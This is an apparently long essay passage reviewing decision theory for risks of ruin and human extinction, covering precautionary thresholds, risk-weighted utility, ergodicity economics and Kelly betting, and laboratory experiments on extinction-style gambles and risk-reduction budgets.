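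Sunstein's main worry is the condition about gains. Precaution is obviously wise when people give up almost nothing for it, but they often have to give up a lot. He argues that eliminating the worst cases from artificial intelligence would also eliminate large gains in health, safety and money. He proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much people lose by avoiding it. For example, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year at best and cost $10 million a year at worst. A rule based only on the worst case would ban it, which makes little sense if society can easily absorb a $10 million loss.

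Another weakness of thresholds is that many risks can each fall below the threshold but add up to a large one. A government that ignores any risk of ruin below 1 in 10,000 could approve 1,000 projects that each fall just under that limit. If the risks are independent, the total chance of ruin is almost 10%. A threshold therefore has to apply to the combined risk of everything the government does, not to each project separately.

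There is also a practical case for a stricter rule than the theory supports. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, notes that politicians may delay precautions because the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. A stricter rule could offset this bias, though it would still need to limit the cost of precautions.

### Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

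The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows extra caution without treating any loss as infinitely bad. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) that it lets a rational person give more weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. In Buchak's view, a risk-averse person thinks a good worst case matters more than a good best case.

Expected utility theory and Buchak's theory both start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each further possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. In expected utility theory, the weight is the chance of doing at least that well. A risk-averse person in Buchak's theory uses a smaller weight, such as the square of that chance.

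*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives the example of someone who can have 30 units of utility for certain or toss a coin for 100 units or nothing. The coin toss has an expected utility of 50. If we square the chance of winning, the toss is worth a quarter of 100, or 25, so a risk-averse person may take the sure 30.

Squaring the chance of survival roughly doubles the weight of a small risk of ruin. A 99% chance of survival counts as about 98%, so a 1% chance of death counts as almost 2%. In the earlier gamble on ten times today's consumption, this lowers the highest acceptable chance of death from 28% to 15% with log utility, and from 7.6% to 3.9% with a gamma of 3. The gamble is still worth taking if the chance of death is low enough. The theory also gives extra weight to the worst outcome of any gamble, even if it is only a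 small loss, so it does not single out ruin.

Extinction may not be the worst outcome either. Pettigrew considers what this means for longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that protect and improve the distant future. His model has four possible futures:

| Future | Utility | Chance if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
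| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 or raise it by the same amount, and the chances of the other futures change in proportion. Expected utility favours lowering it, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Squaring reverses this, because it lowers the happy future's weight to 1 in 10 billion and raises the miserable future's weight to about 1 in 5 million. Under this rule, the donor should raise the chance of extinction to make the miserable future less likely. Pettigrew does not endorse this conclusion. He expects many readers to decide that something is wrong with longtermists' values or their consequentialist ethics, but he takes no position himself.

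One reason to use a risk-averse rule here is that the people affected may be risk-averse. Pettigrew imagines a lead hiker who must decide whether to keep climbing in bad weather and cannot consult the others on the rope. The leader should turn back if some of them would probably prefer to. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a simpler explanation is that people should not expose others to serious harm without their consent.

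They also argue that deferring to future people's attitudes does not work, because our choices affect who will exist. Suppose a woman can have a timid child now, whose life may go very well or very badly, or a bold child later, who is sure to have a fairly good life. The timid child's attitude favours the safe life and the bold child's favours the gamble, so whichever child she has, that child's attitude will count against her choice. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, raises the related problem that there is no known way to combine people's attitudes to risk that respects those attitudes and still works when the population depends on the choice.

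These replies do not work against a donor who is simply risk-averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that there are better ways to prevent a miserable future than hastening extinction, such as working against permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to replace a miserable future with a good one than with extinction. Hastening extinction would also probably require violence, since not everyone would agree to it, and the violence might make a miserable future more likely. I find this reply the most convincing, although nobody has measured how well either kind of intervention would work.

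### Making choices sensitive to rare catastrophes

The economist Chichilnisky (2000) argues in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* that expected utility theory neglects rare disasters. Her proof assumes that utility is bounded. Suppose it always lies between 0 and 100, and one plan's expected utility is one point higher than another's. If we change only the outcomes of events whose total probability is below 0.5%, each plan's expected utility moves by less than half a point. The ranking therefore stays the same, however terrible those outcomes become.

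She proposes three axioms instead. The value of an option must vary smoothly with the utilities of its outcomes, and the ranking of options must be sensitive to both rare and common events. She shows that any rule satisfying all three combines expected utility with a second term that responds to the most extreme and unlikely events.

Her criticism of expected utility is weaker than it sounds. The 0.5% limit shrinks as the two plans get closer in value. A rare disaster always counts in proportion to its probability and the utility lost, so it can decide a close choice.

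It is also unclear how much the new term would help with an ordinary risk of ruin. In one version of her model, the possible states of the world form an endless list, and the new term depends only on the utilities far down the list, so a single disaster with a one in a million chance does not affect the term.

Her practical example is a power company that wants to supply as much electricity as possible while keeping the chance of a blackout low. But the company could do this with expected utility by subtracting a large fixed penalty whenever a blackout occurs.

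The axioms may still describe how some people choose, though that would not show that people ought to choose that way. In *The influence of fear in decisions*, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009) report experiments in which adding a catastrophic outcome to a lottery led some participants to focus on it excessively. They found that the new axioms could explain these choices, while expected utility could not.

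### The value of waiting

Even someone with no special aversion to ruin has a reason to hesitate before an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that delaying such a step to learn more about its effects can be worthwhile.

Suppose a project has an equal chance of being worth +20 or −10. Building it now has an expected value of 5. If the builders can wait to find out which it is, they will build only if the project is good. That gives them an even chance of 20 or nothing, which is worth 10. If waiting costs 2, then waiting is worth 8, so they should still wait. If they could undo the project for free, they could build now, reverse a bad result and expect 10.

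Economists measure this benefit in two ways, which Traeger (2014) compares in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. Here it is 5, because waiting is worth 8 with the new information and only 3 without it. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck measure the net gain from waiting instead of having to decide now, which is 3. If waiting cost more than 5, the builders should go ahead at once.

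The same reasoning can favour acting early, because delay may allow permanent damage. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein therefore recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm pay to keep the option of preventing it later. The OECD points out that spending on a policy can be irreversible too, for example when it buys equipment with only one use.

When the bad outcome is ruin, the value of waiting depends on whether people can learn about the danger without suffering it. Suppose the bad outcome in the example is −1,000 instead of −10. Building now would be worth −490, but waiting for a study that identified every bad project would still be worth 8. If the study missed one in every hundred bad projects, waiting and building whatever passed would be worth only 3. With a bad outcome of −10,000, the same plan would be worth −42, and the builders should abandon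 the project without paying for the study.

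## What does ergodicity economics say about ruin, and is it right?

Ergodicity economics evaluates a gamble by its effect on one person's wealth over time, rather than by its average result across many people. It explains why a gamble with a good average can impoverish almost everyone who keeps taking it. It is less useful for understanding ruin, because its best-known example never takes anyone's wealth to zero and because no player can bet again after extinction.

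### A coin with a good average

In *The infamous coin toss*, the physicist Ole Peters explains the idea with a game in which heads adds 50% to a player's wealth and tails takes away 40%. If many people start with $100 and flip once, half of them have $150 and half have $60, so they average $105. This average across players, called the ensemble average, grows by 5% with every flip.

But a single player who keeps flipping tends to lose money. Heads and then tails turns $100 into $150 and then $90, and the reverse order also leaves $90. Over a long run about half the flips come up heads, so the player loses about 10% every two flips, or 5.1% a flip. This long-run growth rate for a single player is called the time average.

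After 100 flips, the mean wealth is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times the starting sum. The typical player gets 50 heads and 50 tails and ends up with 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the starting sum. A player needs at least 56 heads to break even, and the chance of that is about 14%.

Collins, in *Ergodicity economics a primer*, simulated 10,000 players who each started with $100. After 100 coin flips, the median player had 52 cents and 86% had lost money, while one player had $117 million, 70% of everyone's combined wealth. After 1,000 flips, even mean wealth had dropped to $24. The theoretical mean was over 10²³ dollars, but it depends on runs of luck so rare that none occurred among the 10,000 players.

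A quantity is ergodic if its time average equals its ensemble average. Wealth in this game is not ergodic, since its ensemble average rises by 5% a flip and its time average falls by 5%. If heads always added $50 and tails always took $40, both averages would be a gain of $5 a flip. Peters (2019) argues in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* that economists have used expected values as if they always described what happens to a person over time. In his view, an expected value matches someone's experience in a game like the coin toss only if many players pool their money.

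If two players flip separate coins, then pool their money and split it equally after each round, their typical loss shrinks from 5.1% a round to 0.2%. With three players, their money typically grows by 1.6% a round.

### How much to stake

A player with nobody to pool with can still profit from the coin by staking less. If they stake a fraction *f* of their wealth on each flip, heads multiplies their total wealth by 1 + 0.5*f* and tails multiplies it by 1 − 0.4*f*. A head and a tail together multiply it by 1 + 0.1*f* − 0.2*f*², which is highest when *f* is a quarter.

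| Share of wealth staked | Growth of the mean per flip | Typical growth per flip | Typical result of $100 after 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.4% | $149 |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% | $186 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% | $100 |
| 75% | 3.75% | −1.9% | $15 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | $0.52 |

The mean keeps rising with the stake, but typical growth peaks at a stake of 25% and turns negative above 50%. In 1956, J. L. Kelly published the general rule for finding the stake that maximizes typical growth, and gamblers and some investors have used it since.

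Kelly's rule leads to the same stake as log utility. Wealth after many flips is a product of many factors, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the stake with the fastest long-run growth also has the highest expected log wealth. In expected-utility terms, a Kelly bettor has a gamma of 1. Someone with a gamma of 2 would stake about 12.5%. Someone with a gamma of 0.5 would stake half, and their typical wealth would not grow.

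In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters argues that Bernoulli arrived at the time-average growth rate without realizing it when he proposed log utility. As evidence, Peters points out that Bernoulli also accepted square-root utility (a gamma of 0.5), which has no such link to growth.

The theory therefore explains attitudes to risk by people's circumstances rather than their tastes. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) consider how gains and losses build up instead of using utility functions. If gains and losses add or subtract fixed amounts, people should maximise the expected change in wealth, as if gamma were 0. If they multiply wealth, people should maximise the expected change in its logarithm, as if gamma were 1. The same person can then look bold in the first setting and cautious in the second without any change in personality.

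### Do people choose this way?

Expected utility theory usually treats a person's gamma as stable, so an experiment can test the two ideas by having the same people bet under both sets of rules. Meder, Rabe and colleagues did this with 18 people in Copenhagen (*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, 2021). Each participant started each of two days with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. On one day, nine abstract images each added or subtracted a fixed sum. On the other, nine different images each multiplied the participant's money by a fixed factor, from roughly a half to roughly two.

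Participants first saw how each image changed their money. They then made 312 choices a day between pairs of images, where each pair stood for a fair coin toss between its two effects. They did not see the results. At the end of each day, the researchers picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied them to the participant's money.

Gamma rose in all 18 people when the rules became multiplicative. The average rise was 1.001, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17, compared with a predicted rise of 1. The most likely values were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day.

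A simpler check supported the theory less clearly. In 25 of the 312 choices, someone with a gamma of 0 would pick a different gamble from someone with a gamma of 1. In these choices, participants picked the log-utility gamble 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, as the theory predicts. On the additive day they picked it 49% of the time, though the theory predicts well under half. They were less cautious than on the multiplicative day, but they showed no preference for the gamble with the higher expected value.

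An experiment in Brussels offers weaker support. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, gave 81 people 80 choices between two bets, with the numbers shown. About half also saw a running clock, meant to make them choose by intuition. The bets in each pair had the same expected value, but one was riskier. Under additive rules, they also had the same growth rate, and the clock made no difference. Under multiplicative rules, the safer bet always had the higher growth rate, and people with the clock chose it more often than people without it.

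The researchers conclude that intuition favours growth. But people who had more time to think chose worse by the theory's standard, which is odd for the theory. The researchers suggest that their participants' training in expected values may be part of the reason. The prizes may also have mattered, because only the six people with the most money at the end won anything, which rewards risk-taking.

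The best test so far is *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026), which Peters co-authored. The team preregistered its design and analysis and analysed data from 58 people, none of them trained in finance or another quantitative field. Participants started each session with 1,000 points and learned how nine images affected their points. They then made 160 choices, saw each result immediately and were paid in proportion to their final points, about $75 on average.

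Gamma was about 0.10 in the additive session (95% interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.06 in the multiplicative session (0.66 to 1.46). It was higher in the multiplicative session for all 58 people. Those who were more cautious than others in one session still tended to be more cautious in the other (correlation 0.44). The researchers conclude that a full theory must include both circumstances and personality, though circumstances mattered more in this experiment.

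### Do the results refute expected utility theory?

The experiments refute one version of expected utility theory. Skjold and colleagues say they tested the version in which a person applies the same utility function to each bet separately. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, had already objected to this approach in an early version of the Copenhagen study. They argued that participants kept only the final payout, so the theory should apply to that payout and not to each bet.

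This distinction can change which bets a person is predicted to accept. For example, someone with 1,000 points and log utility over their final total would refuse an even chance of gaining 400 points or losing 300 if it were the last bet. If they were sure of winning another 9,000 points in later rounds, they should accept, because the loss would barely reduce their final total. Under multiplicative rules, later rounds would magnify the gain and the loss alike, so an even chance of gaining 40% or losing 30% would stay unattractive however many rounds followed. The person's utility function is the same throughout, but an experimenter who looked at one bet at a time would estimate gamma at about 0.1 under the additive rules and 1 under the multiplicative ones.

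Real participants could not have worked this out exactly. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, notes that the full calculation for the Copenhagen game would be too much for most supercomputers, and Vanhoyweghen and colleagues make a similar point about their participants, who did not know which bets were coming. But people could still have a rough sense that a fixed loss matters less when many more bets remain.

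The 2026 study also poses a problem for expected utility theory. Most adults own far more than the $75 that participants won on average. If participants had counted their winnings together with everything else they owned, they should have been almost indifferent to risk in both sessions. Their caution under multiplicative rules suggests that they treated the points as separate from the rest of their money, which neither theory explains.

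Doctor and colleagues suggested that the original result may have arisen because multiplicative outcomes are harder to work out and people avoid gambles with unclear odds. Skjold and colleagues responded by showing participants their wealth and the result of every choice, and the effect remained. This makes confusion a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that participants were deliberately maximising growth.

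### Is fast growth what people should want?

Doctor and colleagues also reject the theoretical case against expected utility. They write that expected utility is a way to rank uncertain options, and that it doesn't require anyone to receive the average or meet copies of themselves in parallel universes, or assume that wealth is ergodic. They are right about this. A patient deciding on a single operation can weigh each outcome by its probability without imagining a thousand operations.

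They use their sharpest example to question whether anyone would maximise growth at all costs. Suppose a person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that run for three rounds. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 every round and leaves them with a fraction of a cent. The second has a 99.99% chance each round of multiplying their wealth by ten, but otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000. This gives them a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. Almost everyone would choose the second process, yet the first has the higher average growth rate. The first shrinks wealth by three powers of ten a round, while the second shrinks it by about 19 on average, because the rare fall is large enough to outweigh the likely gains.

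The example also counts against log utility, because log utility has no lower limit. A theory that limits how low utility can go, for example by giving death a utility of zero, avoids the problem.

A defender can reply that three rounds are too few to test a long-run rule. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Adamou accept that luck determines the result of any finite series of bets, and claim only that the growth rate dominates as time passes. In the second process the disaster happens about once in 10,000 rounds, so a person who had to play forever would eventually lose everything. This reply leaves the mathematics intact but gives up the claim that growth is the right guide for a short game. Lawson, who is sympathetic to the theory, shows that the theory amounts to expected utility theory plus an axiom that people rank options by long-run growth, and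 concedes that nobody lives long enough to reach the limit the axiom relies on.

A betting strategy's long-run advantage can take a very long time to appear. With Peters's coin, someone who stakes 25% of their wealth on each flip needs about 3,500 flips to have a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes half that share.

The economist Paul Samuelson made this kind of objection to Kelly's rule decades earlier, in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011, first published in 1979). Samuelson granted that a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than him if both play for long enough, but he still preferred to follow his own taste for risk. A person with a gamma of 2 who bets less than the Kelly amount is not making a mistake, because they give up some growth to avoid bad results that they mind more than a Kelly bettor does.

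Kelly betting can lead to severe losses. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes 1,000 simulated investors who each started with $1,000 and made 700 bets with an average profit of 14% on the money staked. Under Kelly's rule, the median investor finished with about $17,000 and the unluckiest with $18. When investors staked half as much, the median fell to about $8,000 and the worst result rose to $145. Ziemba, who has long recommended Kelly betting, accepts Samuelson's objections as theoretically correct and treats them as reasons to bet less than the full Kelly amount.

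Samuelson also doubted that repetition makes a risk safer. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* recounts how Samuelson offered a colleague a bet, which the colleague turned down while saying he would gladly take 100 of them. Samuelson thought this was inconsistent, because a person who would refuse the bet at any level of wealth should refuse the hundredth, then the ninety-ninth for the same reason, and so on back to the first. His argument fails if the person's willingness to bet changes with their wealth, and Lawson cites later work showing that it can be rational to refuse one bet and accept many.

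### Shrinking wealth is not ruin

Peters's coin toss never ruins anyone in the strict sense, because a player who loses 40% always keeps 60%, and a lucky run could restore any loss. As Ziemba points out, a Kelly bettor never stakes everything, so they cannot go bankrupt if money is infinitely divisible and they don't borrow.

Real money has a smallest unit, and most people and firms fail well before their wealth falls that low. A typical player who stakes everything each time falls from $100 to under a cent in about 175 flips. A firm that had to close after losing 90% of its capital would typically close after about 44 flips. The theory is useful here because it shows how a policy that looks profitable on average can steadily shrink someone's wealth to a level they can't recover from.

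Ergodicity economics gives extreme advice when a single bet can take everything. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of ending up with nothing makes expected log growth minus infinity too. *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation* shows the growth rate falling toward minus infinity as a bettor's stake approaches the size at which one loss would wipe them out. A strict growth maximiser would therefore follow the absolute rule against ruin, refusing even a one in a billion chance of total loss, whatever the prize.

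The growth rule also can't distinguish a large risk of ruin from a small one. A policy with a 1% chance of wiping out a player each year and a policy with a one-in-a-million chance both have a growth rate of minus infinity, although the player lasts 100 years on average under the first and a million years under the second.

Under the Kelly criterion, the usual response to a dangerous bet is to stake less money. A person risking death cannot do the same, because they cannot stake only part of their life.

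### What follows for extinction

Doctor and colleagues' reply to Peters, that nobody has to receive the average, also applies to humanity as a whole. Peters's objection to averages sounds especially fitting in this case because humanity has only one history and cannot share its risks with other planets, so an expected value for humanity averages over worlds that nobody will live in.

A theory about growth rates is of little use for a choice that people face only once. Humanity cannot recover from extinction, so there is no long series of extinctions and recoveries whose growth rate anyone could measure. Humanity does face yearly risks repeatedly for as long as it survives, but the ordinary formula for repeated survival already covers that case without a new theory of choice.

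The theory is more helpful on shared luck. Collins imagines a population in which each individual leaves 1.5 offspring after heads and 0.6 after tails, then dies. If every individual flips a separate coin, the luck averages out, and a population of 10,000 grows by about 5% a generation. If one coin decides for everyone, a typical population shrinks by about 5% a generation and falls below a single member after about 175 generations, even though the average number of offspring is the same. A danger that strikes everyone together can therefore end a species that would have thrived if the same danger had struck each member separately.

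### One gamble, three accounts

Suppose a technology would permanently double everyone's consumption but carry a 1% risk of human extinction. If it succeeds, society can choose to use a new version that offers another doubling at the same risk, and can repeat this as many times as it likes. For simplicity, the comparison counts only people alive today and uses the utility formulas given earlier, in which a year of life is worth six times today's consumption.

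| Account | Offered once | Offered repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, gamma of 1 | Accept | Accept 91 times, for a total risk of 60% |
| Expected utility, gamma of 2 | Accept | Accept 3 times, for a total risk of 3% |
| Ruin aversion, with squared chances of survival and a gamma of 2 | Accept | Accept twice, for a total risk of 2% |
| Ruin aversion, strict rule | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ergodicity economics, if extinction means zero wealth | Refuse | Refuse |
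| Ergodicity economics, if only survivors' wealth counts | Accept | Accept every time, until extinction |

With a gamma of 2, an expected utility maximiser stops after three rounds. Consumption is then eight times today's, and another doubling adds too little to justify a 1% risk. With log utility, society stops much later, as in Jones's first model. If people square the chances of survival, as in the example of Buchak's theory, they stop a round earlier when gamma is 2.

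Ergodicity economics gives opposite answers depending on how it treats extinction. If extinction counts as zero wealth, no prize is large enough to justify risking it, but if the calculation includes only survivors, wealth doubles every round and there is never a reason to stop. The theory doesn't determine which treatment is correct, so someone who uses it to decide about extinction has to judge separately how bad extinction is.

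The three accounts also predict different behaviour, which makes it possible to test them as descriptions of how people choose.

| Change in the choice | Expected utility | Ruin aversion | Ergodicity economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses become percentages of wealth instead of fixed sums | Gamma stays the same if people judge each bet separately | No change unless someone could be ruined | Gamma rises from 0 to 1 |
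| A fatal loss replaces a survivable one with the same utility | Same choice | More caution, if the rule singles out ruin | More caution if the fatal loss ends all growth |
| The chance of ruin falls to one in a billion | People accept it for a real gain | Under a strict rule, people refuse unless the risk is below a threshold | People refuse if ruin means zero wealth |
| The same people face a different kind of bet | Cautious people remain more cautious than others | Cautious people may remain more cautious than others | Everyone adopts the same growth-maximising strategy |

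Skjold and colleagues found the predicted jump in gamma, which supports ergodicity economics, but they also found lasting differences between people, which pure growth maximisation does not predict. They used controls to keep participants' wealth within a workable range, and in both Danish experiments people played with money the researchers had given them. Nobody could be ruined, so the results show how people respond to growth but not how they respond to a loss that ends the game.

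## How do individuals choose when one bad draw ends everything?

In experiments, people are sometimes too careful about ruin and sometimes not careful enough. They respond to the danger, but they often overlook how much they could gain by surviving, and they spend too little on protection against the largest risks.

### Why psychology gives conflicting predictions

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known description of how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand now, treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and are hurt a little less by each further pound they lose.

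Maier and colleagues point out that two features of how people judge risk have opposite effects when a gamble includes a small chance of ruin. People who overestimate a 5% chance of losing everything should be cautious. But if the last pounds lost hurt less than the first, losing everything seems less bad than it should, which makes the gamble more attractive.

When ordinary sums are at stake, people usually choose the cautious option. Suppose someone can pay £10 to avoid a 1% chance of losing £1,000. Using the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, people treat the 1% chance as if it were about 4%, and losing £1,000 feels about 58 times as bad as losing £10, rather than 100 times. The gamble then seems more than twice as bad as the payment, so we would expect most people to pay. It is unclear how to extend this calculation to death or bankruptcy, because nobody knows how large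 a loss to count them as.

The calculation also assumes that people have been told the odds. When they learn about a gamble by trying it, they usually choose as if rare events were less likely than they are, partly because they may never see one. Someone who takes a 1% risk 50 times has about a 60% chance of escaping the bad outcome every time. With ruin the problem is worse, because everyone who is still choosing has escaped it so far.

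Psychologists disagree about how strong this effect is. *Are Black Swans Really Ignored?* reports that experience reduced people's overweighting of small probabilities but did not turn it into underweighting. On that evidence, experience should make people less cautious about rare disasters without making them ignore the danger.

People may also fail to tell one tiny risk from another. Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, gave 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 30 to 70 cents, and asked them to choose between two gambles. For some participants, one gamble was completely safe and the other had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking all their points. A small majority chose the safe one. For the rest, both gambles could take everything, one with a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the other with a risk 15 times higher. Most chose the more dangerous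 gamble, which paid more when it went well.

Participants chose in much the same way whether they had 3,000 points to lose or 7,000, even though the riskier gamble had the higher expected value only for people with fewer than 5,000 points. Perfors and Van Dam repeated the experiment with another 485 people and made the disasters about ten times as likely, so that the less risky gamble was much better for everyone. When both gambles could take everything, a slight majority still chose the riskier one. People seem to notice whether a risk of total loss exists but pay little attention to its size when every option carries it.

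### The Extinction Gambling Task

Maier and colleagues designed the Extinction Gambling Task to test how people choose when a bad draw ends their chance to earn more. Players choose 100 times between two lotteries. The safe lottery pays 1p half the time and nothing otherwise. The risky lottery has a 47.5% chance of paying 10p, a 47.5% chance of paying nothing and a 5% chance of extinction, after which the player earns nothing more. Players keep their earlier winnings in the Keep version and forfeit them in the Lose version.

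In the Keep version, the best strategy is to play safe for 56 rounds and then choose the risky lottery every time. A risky choice pays 4.75p on average and a safe one pays 0.5p, so taking the risk gains 4.25p but carries a 5% chance of losing everything the player could have earned in later rounds. Since 5% of 85p is 4.25p, the risk is worth taking only when the remaining rounds are worth less than 85p, which first happens with 44 rounds left. Players who follow this strategy earn about £1.13 on average but have only a 10% chance of avoiding extinction.

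In the Lose version, players should take far fewer risks, because they can also lose their past winnings. The best strategy includes only about eight risky choices, and 67% of the people who followed it would survive. The exact number of risky choices depends on luck, since someone who wins a few early gambles has more to lose and should stop sooner. The best plan is to take more risks early and fewer later, a pattern Maier and colleagues did not expect before they calculated it. Finding the exact solution requires a computer.

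The 157 players knew the odds and had 20 practice rounds. They received $1.50 plus their winnings. After extinction, a mushroom cloud replaced the piggy bank onscreen, and players had to click through the remaining rounds without earning anything, so they could not finish early by going extinct.

| | Keep version | Lose version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of players | 90 | 67 |
| Survival under the best strategy | 10% | 67% |
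| Actual survival | 23% | 57% |
| Estimated share of risky choices at round 50 | 47% | 10% |

Players clearly understood that extinction was worse in the Lose version. They took fewer risks there and became more careful over time, while players in the Keep version took more risks towards the end. In the Lose version, the survival rate was close enough to the best strategy's that chance could explain the difference. In the Keep version, more than twice as many players survived as would have under the best strategy, and Maier and colleagues conclude that these players were too cautious.

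They suggest that prospect theory may explain why caution appeared in only one version. According to the theory, people tend to avoid risks when choosing between possible gains and accept them when choosing between possible losses. Players may have seen the money already in the piggy bank as something to lose, and the money they had yet to win only as a possible gain.

But players in the Keep version took many of their risks too early, despite their high survival rate. At round 50, nearly half of their choices were risky, when the best strategy is to take no risks. A player who picks the risky lottery at random 28% of the time has a 24% chance of surviving, close to the actual rate, and earns about 91p on average. A player who saved 28 risky choices for the last 28 rounds would have the same chance of surviving but earn about £1.08. This second player earns only 5p less than the best strategy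 would, because they take too few risks. The first player loses another 17p by taking risks at the wrong time.

In an earlier test of the game, *Risky choices with potentially 'fatal' outcomes* (2023), Maier, Kellen and colleagues also found that people timed their risks badly. They took far too many in the early rounds, and many quickly went extinct as a result. The results in the Keep version are therefore weak evidence that people are generally too cautious about ruin. Many players took too few risks overall but still took some when they had the most to lose.

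### Forgetting the future

A later paper, *Decision making under extinction risk* (2025), reports three experiments with three kinds of extinction and near-extinction. Players again tended to choose sensible overall strategies, but the researchers found that loss chasing, scope insensitivity and opportunity cost neglect affected their decisions.

Loss chasing is taking bigger risks after losing to try to win the money back. *Clean Slate* describes four experiments by the economist Alex Imas in which people took more risks after a run of losing bets if their losses were still only recorded on a running tally. Loss chasing is especially dangerous when a risky choice can end the game, because a player who is unlucky at first may turn a small setback into a permanent one.

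Scope insensitivity means responding too little to the size of what is at stake. In this task, a player should be much more worried about extinction with 80 rounds left than with 20. Someone who treats the two situations alike will take too many risks early in the game, too few late, or both.

Opportunity cost neglect means forgetting what one could have earned by choosing differently. A player who goes extinct in the first round of the Keep version loses everything the remaining rounds would have earned, which is more than £1.10 on average with good play. But because the piggy bank is still empty in that round, the player may feel that there is nothing to lose.

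The last two errors matter outside the laboratory because most of the harm from ruin is usually the loss of the future. A 20-year-old who drives dangerously to save five minutes risks perhaps 60 years of life, but the five minutes are easier to picture. Neither error always leads to recklessness. A player who ignored how few rounds were left could be too careful near the end, when extinction would take little from them.

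### Paying to reduce the risk

People can often pay to reduce a danger, not just choose whether to face it. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* (2026) tested how well they do this. Players faced 100 rounds with an extinction risk of 2.5%, 5% or 10%, and extinction took all their winnings and stopped them from earning more. Each 2p they spent halved the risk in that round.

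Suppose extinction would cost a player £2 in past and future winnings, and each halving of the risk costs 2p. Halving a 10% risk removes five percentage points, which is worth 10p. The second halving is worth 5p and the third 2.5p, but the fourth is worth only 1.25p, less than it costs. The player should therefore spend 6p to reduce the risk to 1.25%. By the same reasoning, the player should spend 4p on a 5% risk and 2p on a 2.5% risk, which also reduces each to 1.25%.

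The players spent too much on small risks and too little on larger ones, so they were both too cautious and too reckless in the same game. They also failed to adjust their spending properly as the game went on, and more of them went extinct than would have under the best strategy.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, found a similar pattern when people faced several dangers at once. Their 2,072 American participants imagined running an organisation that works to prevent human extinction. They divided a hypothetical $100 million among three projects, each aimed at a different disaster, with the goal of maximising the chance that none of the disasters happened.

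Humanity must survive every disaster, so if the disasters are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose it has a 4% chance of surviving one disaster and a 40% chance of surviving another. Its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% doubles this to 3.2%. Raising the 4% to 9% instead increases it to 3.6%, even though the improvement is only five percentage points rather than 40, because the overall chance grows by the same proportion as the chance that was improved.

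It follows that the budget should go first to the disaster with the lowest ratio. This ratio is the current chance of surviving the disaster divided by the number of percentage points the full budget would add to that chance. Spending raises the ratio, and once it matches the next lowest, both disasters should receive money.

Suppose the chances of surviving two disasters are 10% and 50%, and the full budget would add 40 percentage points to either. Spending everything on the first disaster gives a 25% chance of surviving both, an even split gives 21%, and spending everything on the second gives 9%. Someone who counted only percentage points would think all three choices were equally good.

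Participants divided the money too evenly. On a measure of evenness that runs from 0 to about 1.1, the best plans averaged 0.83 and participants' plans averaged 1.03. Participants correctly gave more money to projects where it would achieve more, but they did not give enough extra money to projects addressing the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive.

Participants may have misunderstood the task and tried to maximise the sum of the survival chances. Elga and colleagues doubt this, because those participants should have put all their money into the project with the biggest effect, and most people spread it around. A simple rule in which people consider the chance of survival and the effect of the money separately fit the choices better. The researchers estimated that participants gave the chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight the best plans required, and the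 effect of the money about four fifths.

Explaining the problem differently barely changed how people divided the money. In one version, the researchers described how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of how much it would reduce the risk. In another, they also told participants by what factor the full budget would multiply each chance. Of those who saw these factors, 59% failed a test of attention and understanding, compared with about a third in the other versions. Elga and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with an estimate of how much it would reduce the overall risk, so that nobody needs to do the multiplication.

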